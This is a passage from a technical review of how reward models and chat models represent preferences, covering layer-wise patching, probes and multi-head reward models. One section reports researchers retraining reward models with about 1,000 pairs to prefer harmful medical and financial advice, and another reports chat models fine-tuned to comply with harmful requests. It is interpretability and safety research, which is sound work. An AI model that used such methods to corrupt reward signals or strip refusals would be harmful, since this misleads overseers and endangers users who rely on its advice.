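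A cleaner design exists in research on language models. *Test, then Route*, or in full *Test, then Route* (2026), studies how models follow if-then rules in a prompt. It copies only the last token's hidden state from one run to another, one layer at a time, and measures how much of the difference in output the copy restores. For a reward model, one could copy the scored token's hidden state from the chosen response to the rejected one and calculate

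R_ℓ = (r_patched − r_rejected) / (r_chosen − r_rejected)

This copies a scored token onto a scored token, whatever the lengths. R has to equal 1 at the last layer. If R were already 0.9 at layer 20, while the margin along w was still close to zero, the scored token would hold nearly everything the reward depends on, but in a form the head couldn't read yet. If R rose only in the last few layers, a simpler explanation for the late scores would be that attention needs that many layers to gather the response and compress it into one hidden state.

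### A middle layer in language models

*Alignment Is Localized* (Chaudhury, 2025) gives a different depth, concluding that the effects of preference training are concentrated in the middle of the network. But it compares two text-generating models, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version, and neither has a scalar head.

For 80 preference pairs from Anthropic's HH data, Chaudhury calculated how much more probable the chosen response was than the rejected one under both a base model and a tuned model. Chaudhury then replaced the base model's hidden states at one of its 16 layers with the tuned model's hidden states on the same text. This raised the relative probability of the chosen response most in the middle layers and had little effect in early and late ones. Replacing the tuned model's hidden states with the base model's, or inserting random noise, also had little effect.

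The small effect in the late layers is odd. Only normalisation and the unembedding matrix come after the last layer, so a base model given the tuned model's last hidden states should make nearly the same predictions as the tuned model. If those hidden states hardly raise the probability of the chosen responses, the tuned model gives these responses hardly more probability than the base model does. In that case, the much larger effect in the middle layers can't come from transferring the tuned model's preferences. It might come from combining the early layers of one model with the later layers of another.

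Chaudhury also used LASSO, a form of regression that sets the coefficients of less useful variables to zero, to predict the effect of patching from the distance between the two models' hidden states at each layer. Only layer 8 had a nonzero coefficient, which the paper presents as confirmation. However, the coefficient is −0.18, so a larger difference between the models at layer 8 went with a smaller gain. LASSO also tends to keep only one of several correlated variables, and the distances at neighbouring layers are probably correlated.

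Another test kept only four directions of variation in the tuned model's hidden states at layer 9. Patching these into the base model raised log probability by an average of 161.6, compared with 160.3 for the full hidden states. Chaudhury concludes that preference training acts through a few directions. The paper gives the share of variance in the four directions as 0.986 in one place and about 15% in another, so it is hard to tell how much information the smaller patch left out.

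It's also unclear how much of this concerns preferences. Chaudhury describes the tuned model as supervised fine-tuned in the methods section but labels it as trained with DPO in a figure. Any comparison with the base model will also reflect everything else instruction tuning changed, including the ability to hold a conversation.

Broader studies of language models have not found one consistent depth. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* trained probes to tell chosen from rejected responses in three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, before and after six kinds of preference training. The probes did best in early-middle or middle-late layers, depending on the model and the method. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), the hidden states of preferred and dispreferred responses became steadily easier to tell apart with depth.

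The best layer also depends on the task. *Layer by Layer* (2025) compares the layers of three language models on tasks such as grouping similar texts, and some intermediate layer nearly always beats the last one, by 2% to 16% on average. By contrast, *Probing Preference Representations* trains probes for qualities such as correctness and verbosity on four layers in each of two reward models, and the last layer does best in both. In the larger model, however, it tests no layers between 24 and 32, where most of Skywork's margin appears.

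All these probe and similarity results show which layers contain information about quality or preference, but the score could still form late. A reward model could recognise a false claim in a response at layer 16 and lower the projection onto w only at layer 30.

### Concept directions at the last layer

The late margins raise the question of which concepts align with the reward direction once it has formed. Nadaf tested six. For each concept, he took pairs of texts with more and less of it, averaged the differences between their hidden states, and measured the cosine between the resulting concept direction and w. He then added the concept direction to the hidden state at several strengths and measured the slope of the reward against strength. The table adds the ratio of that slope to the cosine.

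| Concept | Cosine, Skywork | Slope, Skywork | Slope ÷ cosine | Cosine, ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.340 | 1.002 | 2.95 | 0.074 |
| Verbosity | 0.323 | 0.911 | 2.82 | −0.052 |
| Helpfulness | 0.290 | 0.847 | 2.92 | 0.080 |
| Formality | 0.287 | 0.825 | 2.87 | 0.047 |
| Confidence | 0.261 | 0.766 | 2.93 | 0.062 |
| Hedging | 0.245 | 0.711 | 2.90 | 0.080 |

The Skywork cosines are far above chance, and are roughly what they would be if w weighted a dozen unrelated features equally. The ArmoRM cosines are much smaller, but they again use the average of 19 directions.

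Nadaf presents the slopes as causal evidence, but for Skywork they repeat the cosines in other units. By default, his software adds the concept direction v at the last layer. Ignoring normalisation, adding α times v there changes the reward by

α (w · v) = α × (length of w) × (cosine of v with w)

The length of w is the same for every concept, so the slope must be a constant times the cosine, and that constant is about 2.9 in all six rows. Nadaf's nearly straight lines don't show that the model represents agreement as a single direction, because adding any vector at that point would give a nearly straight line. Adding the directions in a middle layer would be a real test, since the later layers could amplify, cancel or reverse the change.

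The labels are doubtful too. Confidence and hedging are close to opposites, yet both have positive cosines of similar size. The model may reward both over a flat statement. But all six cosines lie between 0.245 and 0.340, which suggests that the texts with more of each concept had something else in common, such as being longer or more carefully written.

Tests with whole responses also conflict with the cosines. When Nadaf gave Skywork pairs of texts that differed mainly in tone or length, it scored the confident versions below the hedged ones and the longer versions below the shorter ones, although confidence and verbosity both have positive cosines. It also strongly penalised flattering agreement with false claims. Nadaf suggests that the model rewards substantive agreement and penalises flattery. This is plausible but doesn't explain the results for confidence and length. Each test used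 only two or three pairs, so the conflict may be due to chance.

### What late scores imply for an evaluative variable

Most of Skywork's margin appears much later than layer 16, so the middle layers probably write their features mostly on directions where w · d is near zero, and the last few layers convert them to directions that the head reads. If layer 16 wrote a feature for harmful advice on a direction with a large negative w · d, the margin would appear at that layer and the residual stream would carry it to the end.

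The conversion could take two forms. The late MLPs might combine the features for harmful advice, errors and unanswered questions into one evaluative variable and write it along w. Or they might rewrite each feature separately on a new direction with a positive or negative component along w, and the reward head would then weigh the features directly. The reward lens records only the projection onto w at each layer, and both forms can produce the same projections.

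Another of Nadaf's measurements is relevant to the choice between them. For each of the four qualities, he averaged the difference between the last hidden states of chosen and rejected responses. The cosines between the four resulting directions ranged from 0.534 to 0.917 in Skywork and from 0.341 to 0.954 in ArmoRM. This resembles the test of whether a direction learned from one quality transfers to another. The directions for avoiding harmful advice and for avoiding URLs have a cosine of 0 in Model A and 0.67 in Model B, where they share the evaluative variable.

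The four directions may be similar because the chosen responses have similar content. RewardBench pairs don't isolate one quality, and a response that wins on helpfulness may also be more accurate, better written and longer. An evaluative variable would have to make the directions similar along w in particular, since the head uses only that component. The largest cosine with w among the six concepts is 0.34. If two directions both had that cosine, their shared component along w would add only 0.34 × 0.34, or about 0.12, to the cosine between them.

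Nadaf doesn't report how closely the four quality directions line up with w. If their cosines with w are similar to those of the concepts, most of what the four directions share is orthogonal to w and doesn't affect the score at the last layer. Removing each direction's component along w and measuring the cosines between the directions again would show how much of their similarity remains.

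## Can the score change while the model still recognises the content?

Nadaf measured reward models as their developers released them, and those models normally penalise the harmful advice they recognise. If recognition and scoring are separable, further training should be able to change one without the other. Puri and Prakash have come closest to testing this, by training two Skywork models to prefer harmful advice.

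### Reversing a preference with 1,000 pairs

The two models are second-generation Skywork reward models, whose developers trained them on 26 million preference pairs. One is built from Llama 3.1 8B and the other from Qwen3 8B. Puri and Prakash used the language model DeepSeek V4 Pro to write 1,000 medical questions and 1,000 financial ones, each with a sound answer and a harmful one. They marked the harmful answer as chosen.

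In one pair, a parent describes a two-year-old's first seizure during a fever. Both answers correctly suggest a febrile seizure. The sound answer says a doctor should see the child that day, and the harmful one says there is usually no need to rush to the emergency department. No single word identifies the harmful answer. The researchers also kept the answers similar in length and hedging, and the questions included no belief or plan that an answer could endorse to flatter the user.

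They trained each model on one subject for 63 steps using LoRA, which keeps a network's original weights fixed and trains small matrices that are added to them. They trained the scalar head directly. As a control, they trained another copy of each model the same way on 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the politer one was marked as chosen.

The test used 799 new pairs on eight subjects, written by a different language model, Claude Opus 4.8. The table gives the results for the Llama-based model. The margin is the reward for the harmful answer minus the reward for the sound one.

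| | Before | Politeness control | Medical | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the harmful answer scored higher | 0% | 9.5% | 87.6% | 97.6% |
| Average margin | −37.1 | −3.0 | +2.6 | +3.6 |
| Angle between the answers at the scored token | 27.6° | 4.0° | 3.5° | 4.0° |
| Angle between the answers, averaged over all tokens | 28.8° | 23.9° | 22.3° | 22.5° |
| Angle between sound answers and w | 77.9° | 89.9° | 90.0° | 90.3° |
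| Angle between harmful answers and w | 92.8° | 91.1° | 89.0° | 88.9° |

Elsewhere the paper gives 95.5% for the financial model, but its figures for the eight subjects average 97.6%. The Qwen-based model rose from 0% to 91.5% with medical training and to 95.7% with financial training, and its control reached 7.3%.

The retrained models remained competent in general. On RewardBench 2, the Llama-based model's score fell from 83.8 to 78.5 with medical training and 79.0 with financial training. Its score on the safety questions fell from 96.3 to 85.3 and 89.8 respectively. So a model that almost always preferred harmful advice in one test still usually picked the safe response on RewardBench 2.

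The preference also spread unevenly to open-ended questions. On pairs about a troublesome husband, the harmful answer scored higher 69% of the time after medical training and 90% after financial training. On pairs about historical figures, it scored higher at most 3% of the time.

Puri and Prakash conclude that the models learned something narrower than a general preference for harm. Part of what they learned may be a preference for reassurance. The harmful answers tend to be more reassuring, and the researchers suggest this might explain why even the politeness control preferred some of them.

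### Is a reversed preference evidence of recognition?

A model that could no longer distinguish sound advice from harmful advice would score the harmful answer higher in about half the pairs. The financial model scored it higher in 97.6%, so reversing its ranking would put the sound answer first in almost every pair, at least for advice of this kind. Information that distinguishes the two answers must therefore still reach the scored token, although its effect on the reward is now the opposite.

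However, the training required the model to keep this information, because it can't consistently prefer harmful answers without distinguishing them from sound ones. The politeness control is a better test of whether the model still recognises the difference when training doesn't require it to. The control still scored the sound answer higher in 90.5% of pairs, although its average margin shrank by 92%, from 37.1 points to 3.0.

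Scores near 50% are harder to interpret. The medical model preferred harmful advice about relationships in 55% of pairs. It may have failed to recognise the harm in many of those pairs, or recognised it and given it almost no weight.

### What the angles add

The reward can be written in terms of the angle α between the hidden state and w. Leaving out the constant b,

r = (length of w) × (length of h) × cos α

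Before retraining, w had a length of 0.99. The average hidden state for sound answers had a length of 145 and a cosine of 0.209 with w, so the average reward for those answers was about 0.99 × 145 × 0.209, or 30. The same calculation gives −7 for harmful answers. After medical training, the average reward was 0 for sound answers and +2.6 for harmful ones.

After the rotation that Puri and Prakash describe, harmful answers were only 1.0° to 1.4° closer to w than sound ones across the four harmful fine-tunes. The answers' vectors hardly changed in length and are nearly the same length for both kinds of answer, so the answer at the smaller angle gets the higher reward. The angles are therefore another measure of the reversed preference, not an explanation of it. They also show that about three-quarters of the change came from sound answers losing their high rewards, while harmful answers gained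 comparatively little.

The angles do show that the change happened in the hidden states, since the head barely moved (its cosine with the original was above 0.9999). But the training schedule practically guaranteed this. The learning rate peaked at 0.00001 and then declined, and the optimiser, a version of Adam, changes each weight by at most roughly the learning rate at each step. Over 63 steps, each of the head's 4,096 weights could move by about 0.0003, so w as a whole could change by at most

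0.0003 × √4096 ≈ 0.02

or 2% of its length. Now suppose the hidden states had stayed fixed and only w had changed. The hidden states of the two answers in a pair were about 70 units apart, so a change in w of size s could move the average margin by at most 70s. Closing a margin of 37 would have needed a change of at least 37/70, or 0.53, more than 25 times what the schedule allowed.

The training therefore had to change the backbone. The result is compatible with reshaping, but also with an earlier layer now using different weights to compute an evaluative variable.

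### Why did everything move closer together?

At the scored token, the angle between sound and harmful answers fell from 27.6° to about 4° whether training favoured harm or politeness. Puri and Prakash call this compression and attribute it to narrow fine-tuning in general. It appeared in all eight of their retrained reward models, including two in which they trained every weight instead of using LoRA. The average margin also shrank.

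One setting may account for much of it. The training loss included a reward-centring term with a coefficient of 0.01. In its usual form, this term adds

0.01 × (r_chosen + r_rejected)²

to the loss for each pair, to keep rewards close to zero. If both answers in a politeness pair started with rewards of about 30, like the sound answers in the test, the penalty would be 0.01 × 60², or 36. The Bradley-Terry loss for two nearly tied answers is only about 0.7. Early training would then have consisted mostly of pulling rewards towards zero, and the control's average reward for sound answers did end up at 0.1. Retraining the control without the penalty would show how much of the compression it causes.

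The researchers also examined the models after 10 of the 63 steps. By then, the difference between the two answers' angles to w had shrunk by 70% in the Llama-based model and 60% in the Qwen-based one, but the models still preferred sound advice in at least 91% of pairs. The paper's title, *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, refers to this order. Some of it was inevitable, because a margin that goes from −37 to +3 has to shrink to zero before it changes sign, but the angle between the answers' hidden states did not have to shrink.

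### Does the content stay distinguishable?

Averaged over all the tokens of a response, the angle between sound and harmful answers fell only from 28.8° to about 22.5°. This suggests that the model still represents the two answers differently as it processes them, and that training mainly changed what later components write to the scored token.

This may be right, but the averaged angle is weak evidence for it. Two answers that use different words will have different hidden states whether or not the model recognises one as harmful. For comparison, we would need the angle between two sound answers to the same question. The averaged states also come from the last layer, where the head reads only the scored token. The states at other tokens in that layer can't affect the reward, so training did not optimise them directly.

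The model may still distinguish the two classes at the scored token, despite the small angle between them there. Puri and Prakash's figures for how closely hidden states align with their class average imply that a typical answer was about 9° from that average before medical training and about 2° afterwards. The spread within each class therefore shrank along with the difference between the classes, and a classifier can separate two groups that are 1° apart if each is tight enough. The reward already separates them to some extent, since the medical model ranked the harmful answer higher in 99% of medical pairs.

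The researchers didn't test recognition directly, for example by training a probe for harmful advice before and after retraining. Their appendices cover the surface features of the text, the lengths and angles of the hidden states, and further training runs, but not whether the model can still identify harm by any means other than its reward.

LoRA would make one such test easy, because its adjustments can be switched off layer by layer. If the preference still reversed with the adjustments active only in the last eight layers, the first 24 layers would be identical to the original model's and would still recognise whatever they recognised before retraining. If the preference reversed only with the adjustments in the early layers active, retraining might have altered recognition as well.

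There are other reasons for caution. Both models come from one developer, and most of the results rest on a single training run per condition. Language models wrote all the training and test pairs, which contain only one kind of harm, plausible bad advice.

### The same pairs in language models

Puri and Prakash used the same pairs to train the two language models behind the reward models. Some runs used DPO on the full pairs, and others used supervised fine-tuning on only the chosen (harmful) answers. They counted a language model as preferring the harmful answer if it gave that answer a higher average log probability per token.

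| | Llama, medical | Llama, financial | Qwen, medical | Qwen, financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model before training | 24.8% | 24.8% | 22.5% | 22.5% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 54.2% | 56.1% | 46.3% | 47.4% |
| After DPO | 66.8% | 71.2% | 30.0% | 30.9% |
| Reward model | 87.6% | 97.6% | 91.5% | 95.7% |

They conclude that reward models are more vulnerable to this kind of reversal. The comparison is not quite a fair test of that claim, because DPO trains a model to raise the ratio of the chosen answer's probability to the rejected one's above its starting value, not necessarily to make the chosen answer more probable than the rejected one.

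Suppose a sound answer and a harmful answer of equal length start with average log probabilities of −1.0 and −1.3 per token, and DPO moves them to −1.2 and −1.25. The implicit reward is proportional to the change, which is −0.2 for the sound answer and +0.05 for the harmful one, so it favours the harmful answer. The table would still count this pair as a preference for the sound answer, because that answer still has the higher log probability. Some of the language models may therefore have reversed their preferences more fully than the table suggests, and calculating their implicit rewards would show whether they did.

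DPO instead widened the angle between sound and harmful answers, from 19.0° to 51.0–56.4° in Llama and from 18.9° to 25.5–26.8° in Qwen. Most of Llama's preferences therefore reversed without compression. Qwen still preferred the sound answer in about 70% of pairs after DPO, so it isn't an example of reversal by this measure.

Earlier research on DPO similarly found that a model's output can change while its weights stay nearly the same. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined GPT-2 after DPO had trained it to write less toxic text. Every parameter had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original value, including the MLP vectors that promote toxic words. The model could still produce toxic text through these vectors, but many tiny changes elsewhere added up to prevent it. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) attributes the reduction in several models, including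 Llama 3.1 8B, to four groups of neurons that shift together, some promoting toxic text and others promoting its opposite. Both papers concern the ability to write toxic text, which differs from the ability to recognise it.

### Harmfulness and refusal

A closer parallel is a chatbot handling a harmful request. It has to recognise that the request is harmful and then refuse it, much as a reward model has to recognise harmful advice and then lower the score. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tested whether three chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it.

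They compared the model's hidden states at the last token of the user's request and at the last of the formatting tokens that follow it. The useful cases were the model's mistakes, when it answered a harmful request or refused a harmless one, such as a question about how to "strangle options" in finance. At the end of the request, the hidden states of harmful requests mostly resembled each other whether or not the model refused them. At the end of the formatting tokens, the hidden states of refused requests resembled each other whether or not the requests were harmful.

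Zhao and colleagues then computed two directions from the model's hidden states. The harmfulness direction was the average difference between harmful and harmless requests at the first position, and the refusal direction was the average difference between refused and accepted requests at the second. The cosine between them was only about 0.1 in Llama 2. Adding either direction to the hidden states could make a model refuse harmless requests, so that result alone doesn't distinguish the two.

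The researchers followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request the right answer is "No", which is also a typical way to begin a refusal. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", whereas adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". This is the expected difference if one direction represents harm and the other represents refusing. The comparison wasn't perfectly matched, because the researchers added the refusal direction to every token but the harmfulness direction only to those before the question.

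They also fine-tuned a model on 50 to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests. The model began to accept new harmful requests, but its hidden states for them remained about as close to those for other harmful requests as before. Adding the refusal direction still made the model refuse, though the effect weakened slightly with more training. Fine-tuning apparently left the model able to recognise harmful requests and to refuse, but weakened the connection between the two.

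Later studies support the finding that recognition survives. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, fine-tuned three language models until they complied with nearly all harmful requests in a test. New probes trained on the late layers could still separate harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly, but they could have used different directions from those that separated the requests before fine-tuning. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, avoided this problem by training a probe before fine-tuning and reusing it unchanged. It still ranked harmful requests above harmless ones in most cases, but its scores had often shifted so far that classifying requests with the original cut-off was little better than guessing.

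Lee and colleagues also found that base models with no safety training separate the same requests almost as well. The representation that survives may be a general one from pretraining that has little to do with safety. It also partly reflects wording. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful.

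Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, set to zero about one in every 100,000 to 200,000 weights in chat models, choosing weights that contributed to harmful answers but not to ordinary ones. The models then produced far less harmful text, even when the researchers had disabled refusal, but could still recognise harmful requests and explain the risks.

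### How far does the parallel hold?

The refusal direction has some properties expected of an evaluative variable. Zhao and colleagues calculated it separately for different kinds of harm in Qwen2. The refusal direction for hateful and violent requests had an average cosine similarity of 0.89 with the refusal directions for other kinds, compared with 0.6 for the harmfulness directions, so different kinds of harm seem to lead to a fairly uniform tendency to refuse. But *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and found that their directions differ, although they share a large common component.

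The directions also separate late in the model, much as the score appears late in Skywork. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that harmfulness and refusal point in similar directions in the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B and are nearly at right angles in the late layers. Four other model families had a similar structure. The researchers also found directions for harmfulness and refusal while the model was writing its response. This matters for the comparison because reward models judge responses, while most of the other studies looked only at requests.

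However, a harmful request usually contains recognisable words and topics, whereas the bad advice in Puri and Prakash's pairs answers an innocent question and is often wrong in only one medical or financial detail. Probes that separate harmful from harmless requests might do badly on such advice, before or after fine-tuning.

The two kinds of fine-tuning also differ in whether the model still needs to recognise harm. A chatbot trained to comply with everything no longer needs to, though it may still do so, while a reward model trained to prefer harm must recognise it to score it higher.

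Nobody appears to have run an equivalent of the "Certainly" or "No" test on a reward model. The test would need prompts for which a harmful answer deserves a high score, such as a request for dangerous burn advice to use in a first-aid quiz. Researchers could take a direction for harmful advice from a middle layer and add it to the hidden states for both the quiz prompt and an ordinary question about burns. If the direction represents harmful content, and the model scores answers according to what the prompt requests, the reward should rise for the quiz and fall for the ordinary question. If the direction represents a low evaluation, the reward should fall for both.

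## What can a probe on a reward model show?

Puri and Prakash could have trained a probe to test whether their altered reward models still recognised harmful advice. A successful probe would show that the information is present at the scored token, but not that the score depends on it.

To train a linear probe for false claims, for example, researchers take the hidden state h at the scored token and fit a weight vector p and a constant c so that

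σ(p · h + c)

is close to 1 for responses with a false claim and close to 0 for the others. The scalar head has the same form, with w in place of p, but the two directions can be at right angles. This is why a probe for harmful advice would succeed on both Model A and Model B.

A probe can also succeed when the model has no separate feature for the quality being probed. Suppose a reward model's last hidden state had collapsed onto w, so that it encoded only the reward. If accurate responses usually get higher rewards, a probe for accuracy would still do well by using the reward. Predicting the labels from the reward alone would show how much of a probe's success the reward explains.

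### Control tasks

A flexible probe may learn a task by itself, with little help from the model. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They also trained the same kind of probe on a control task, in which every word in the vocabulary was given a random part of speech. A probe can learn random labels only by memorising them, so the gap between the two accuracies, which they call selectivity, indicates how much of the probe's success reflects the model.

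A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, so its selectivity, the difference between the two scores, was 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The hidden-layer probe's accuracy on the real task was no better evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's, and arguably worse.

The method needs some adaptation for reward models. If every response had its own random label, a probe would score at chance on new responses whatever the model represented. The random label has to belong to something that recurs, such as the prompt, with some responses to each prompt in the training set and others in the test set. A high score on this control would mean that a probe for harmful responses may be recognising dangerous prompts. Information about the prompt does little to explain a preference, because both responses in a pair share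 the prompt.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes control tasks as unlike real language because they always give a word such as "love" the same random label, while in real text it can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.48% on a control task, which made it look like the least selective of those tested, although other evidence pointed to the opposite. The paper's explanation is that a model may still have the information needed to learn random labels. If the activations make each word easy to identify, a probe can look up its label.

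Some probes are the difference between two average hidden states, with no further training. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) tests such probes against random labels and random directions. SparseRM used random directions for a similar purpose.

### Removing what the probe found

Control tasks help establish that information is present. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) proposes testing whether a model uses that information by removing it and measuring how the model's behaviour changes. The paper removed properties such as part of speech from the activations of BERT, another early language model, and measured the effect on its word predictions. It found that high probe accuracy for a property did not mean that BERT used that property.

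For a reward model, we can scale p to length one and remove the hidden state's component along it:

h′ = h − (p · h) p

If we ignore normalisation, doing this at the last layer changes the reward by

−(p · h)(w · p)

Suppose p · h is 10 for a response with a false claim. Removing the direction raises the reward by 2 points if w · p is −0.2, but by only 0.03 if w · p is −0.003. The probe could be equally accurate in both cases.

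The effect of removing the probe's direction at the last layer can be calculated directly, so it is more informative to remove the direction in an earlier layer and let the rest of the network run. Researchers then need to train a new probe, because the same information may lie along other directions. If the new probe succeeds, they remove its direction too and repeat until new probes fail. By then they may have removed dozens of directions, which could damage the model in other ways. Removing the same number of random directions would show how much of the change in reward comes from general damage.

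### What MRMBench measured

The largest probing study of reward models is MRMBench, which Huo and colleagues built from two existing datasets. Its harmlessness labels come from PKU-SafeRLHF, which includes deliberately harmful responses. Its labels for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity come from HelpSteer, in which people rated each response from 0 to 4. The easy version divides responses into two classes for each quality, and the hard version into three.

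Huo and colleagues trained linear probes on 35 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, including several ordinary language models for comparison. The table gives percentage accuracy on the easy version for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the Skywork model that Nadaf studied, and URM, the reward model with the highest average. The first column of numbers, inferred from the published results, gives the score for always guessing the more common label.

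| Quality | Always guessing the common label | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Skywork | URM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.5 | 80.4 | 89.0 | 87.5 |
| Helpfulness | 71.7 | 66.3 | 70.8 | 74.7 |
| Correctness | 74.5 | 69.4 | 72.7 | 75.6 |
| Coherence | 72.6 | 67.0 | 70.1 | 72.6 |
| Complexity | 90.9 | 89.1 | 90.8 | 90.9 |
| Verbosity | 82.2 | 79.1 | 81.9 | 82.2 |
| Average | 74.4 | 75.2 | 79.2 | 80.6 |

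Huo and colleagues don't report this baseline, but their results make it fairly easy to reconstruct. Two reward models, made from unrelated language models with 2 and 3 billion parameters, got almost exactly the scores in the first column. Both also scored 71.7% for helpfulness on the hard version, even though it has three classes. The two versions apply the label "helpful" to the same responses, so a probe that always answered "helpful" would get this score.

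Huo and colleagues conclude that reward models capture human preferences effectively, but their probes give strong evidence only for harmlessness. On that quality, Skywork's probe beat the guessing rate by more than 34 points and Llama's by nearly 9. On the other five qualities, Skywork's probes did no better than guessing. URM's probes did slightly better on helpfulness and correctness, but the standard error with 1,038 test responses is about 1.4 points.

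These low scores don't show that the information is missing, though. About 58% of the training responses were helpful, compared with roughly 72% of the test responses, so a probe may set its cut-off in the wrong place. A probe that recognised 75% of the helpful responses and 60% of the unhelpful ones would clearly have learned something. Its accuracy on this test set would still be only

0.717 × 75% + 0.283 × 60% = 70.8%

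which is Skywork's score. Reporting accuracy separately for each class would distinguish this probe from one that always gives the same answer.

The probes may also have had too little training. They made one pass through the data, or about 100 updates. On RM-Mistral-7B, the model in the mitochondria example, the probes scored 67.3% on the easy version of harmlessness and 79.3% on the hard one. But merging two of the three classes in the hard probe's answers would give a score of at least 79.3% on the easy version. The hidden states must therefore have contained information that the easy probe missed.

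### Do better probe scores go with better reward models?

MRMBench accuracy does predict how well a reward model works in training. Huo and colleagues trained ten reward models from two Llama models, using 50,000 to 400,000 preference pairs, then used each to train the same language model through reinforcement learning. For each of the six qualities, probe accuracy correlated above 0.8 with how often the trained language model beat the original on that quality. For overall performance, the correlation was 0.89, compared with 0.78 for RM-Bench and 0.34 for RewardBench, two tests that use preference pairs.

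This makes MRMBench promising for choosing between reward models, but it is weak evidence that the reward models use what the probes detect. The ten models differed only in their base model and the amount of preference data. A larger base model and more data would probably improve both the hidden states and the scores, even if the scores depended on information other than what the probes detect.

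### Inference-time probing

Huo and colleagues also claim to identify which qualities a reward model relies on when it scores a particular response. Their method, inference-time probing, groups labeled responses by quality and class and averages the hidden states in each group to get a centroid. It then measures the distance from a new response's hidden state h to every centroid. Huo and colleagues interpret a small distance to a harmlessness centroid as a sign that the reward relies on whether the response is harmful.

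The calculation never uses w, so replacing the scalar head with one that ignored harm, or with random numbers, would leave every distance unchanged. The method would therefore give the same estimate of reliance on harmlessness for a reward model that didn't use it.

We can see how much the distance leaves out by splitting it into two parts. If c is a centroid and r_c is the reward that the head would give it, then, ignoring normalisation,

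(distance from h to c)² = ((r − r_c) / length of w)² + (distance at right angles to w)²

Only the part along w affects the reward. In Puri and Prakash's Llama-based model, before retraining, sound and harmful answers to the same question were about 70 units apart, with a component of about 37 units along w. That component made up less than a third of the squared distance.

The distances may instead reflect the topic. In one of Huo and colleagues' examples, the question "How to make a pipe bomb?" was close to the harmlessness centroids. But those centroids come from PKU-SafeRLHF, which contains many dangerous requests, while the other five sets of centroids come from HelpSteer. A question about bombs would probably be closer to the PKU-SafeRLHF centroids whatever the reward depended on.

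The method was still useful in training. Huo and colleagues discarded responses that were far from every centroid because they considered the rewards for those responses less reliable. The resulting language model won 62.5% of comparisons. The win rate was 57.3% with no filtering and 54.3% when they discarded the same number of responses at random.

This fits a simpler explanation, in which the distance measures how familiar a response is. Huo and colleagues also varied the number of centroids, and the win rate was 63.5% with two per quality and 63.0% with one. Nearly all of the benefit remained with a single centroid, which averages harmful and harmless responses together and so can't show which kind a new response resembles.

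### ArmoRM's heads as probes

ArmoRM uses linear probes as part of the reward model itself. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, froze the backbone of an 8-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry reward model and fitted 19 linear heads to its last hidden state. Each head was trained to predict a different rating, such as helpfulness, truthfulness, safety or the readability of code. The ratings came from eight datasets, some labeled by people and others by GPT-4.

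A small network reads the prompt and gives each head a weight g_i, so that safety can count for more on a dangerous request than on a mathematics problem. Most of the heads' outputs correlated strongly with verbosity, so Wang and colleagues also subtracted a multiple of the verbosity head's output from each of them:

r = Σ g_i (r_i − λ_i r_verbosity)

In ArmoRM, each λ_i is chosen to make the correlation with verbosity zero on a reference dataset. For any one prompt, the reward is still a weighted sum of linear heads, so ArmoRM has a reward direction for each prompt.

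The new heads raised the RewardBench score from 83.6 to 89.0 and the score on its reasoning questions from 86.4 to 97.3. The backbone was the same, so its hidden states must have contained information about good reasoning that the original scalar head did not use effectively.

A probe on the last layer can't detect such an improvement. Huo and colleagues tested the reward models ArmoRM and FsfairX, the second of which appears to have supplied ArmoRM's backbone. Although the two calculate their rewards differently, they had identical accuracies on all six tasks in the hard version of MRMBench and were within 1.5 points of each other on the easy version.

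### Why do the heads agree so often?

If a reward model computes one evaluative variable, probes for different good qualities might all read that variable. In May 2026, an independent researcher tested how closely ArmoRM's heads agree on the 1,600 responses in 800 HH preference pairs, and published the results informally, without peer review. Of the 171 pairs of heads, 25 had an absolute rank correlation above 0.7. The correlation between helpfulness and correctness was 0.943, and the mean absolute correlation across all pairs was 0.454.

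Some of the labels in this analysis look wrong. It includes heads for relevance, engagement and depth, but Wang and colleagues list no such objectives. It also has separate heads for safety and harmlessness, while they list only one safety objective. The number of high correlations and their average don't depend on the labels, and helpfulness and correctness are both on their list.

The heads' weight vectors were almost at right angles to one another, which may seem hard to reconcile with such high correlations. But two heads can give similar outputs if the hidden states vary much more along one direction than along others. Let u, a and b be directions of length one at right angles to each other, and suppose two heads have the weights

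w₁ = 0.2u + a and w₂ = 0.2u + b

The cosine between them is only 0.04/1.04, or about 0.04. Suppose the hidden states have a standard deviation of 20 along u and 1 along a and b, and that these components vary independently. Each output then has a variance of 0.04 × 400 + 1 = 17, and their covariance is 16, so the correlation between the outputs is 16/17, or about 0.94.

The direction u could be an evaluative variable. ArmoRM's backbone had already learned to produce a single reward, so its hidden states probably vary a lot along the original reward direction. The heads for helpfulness, correctness and honesty could all use that variation.

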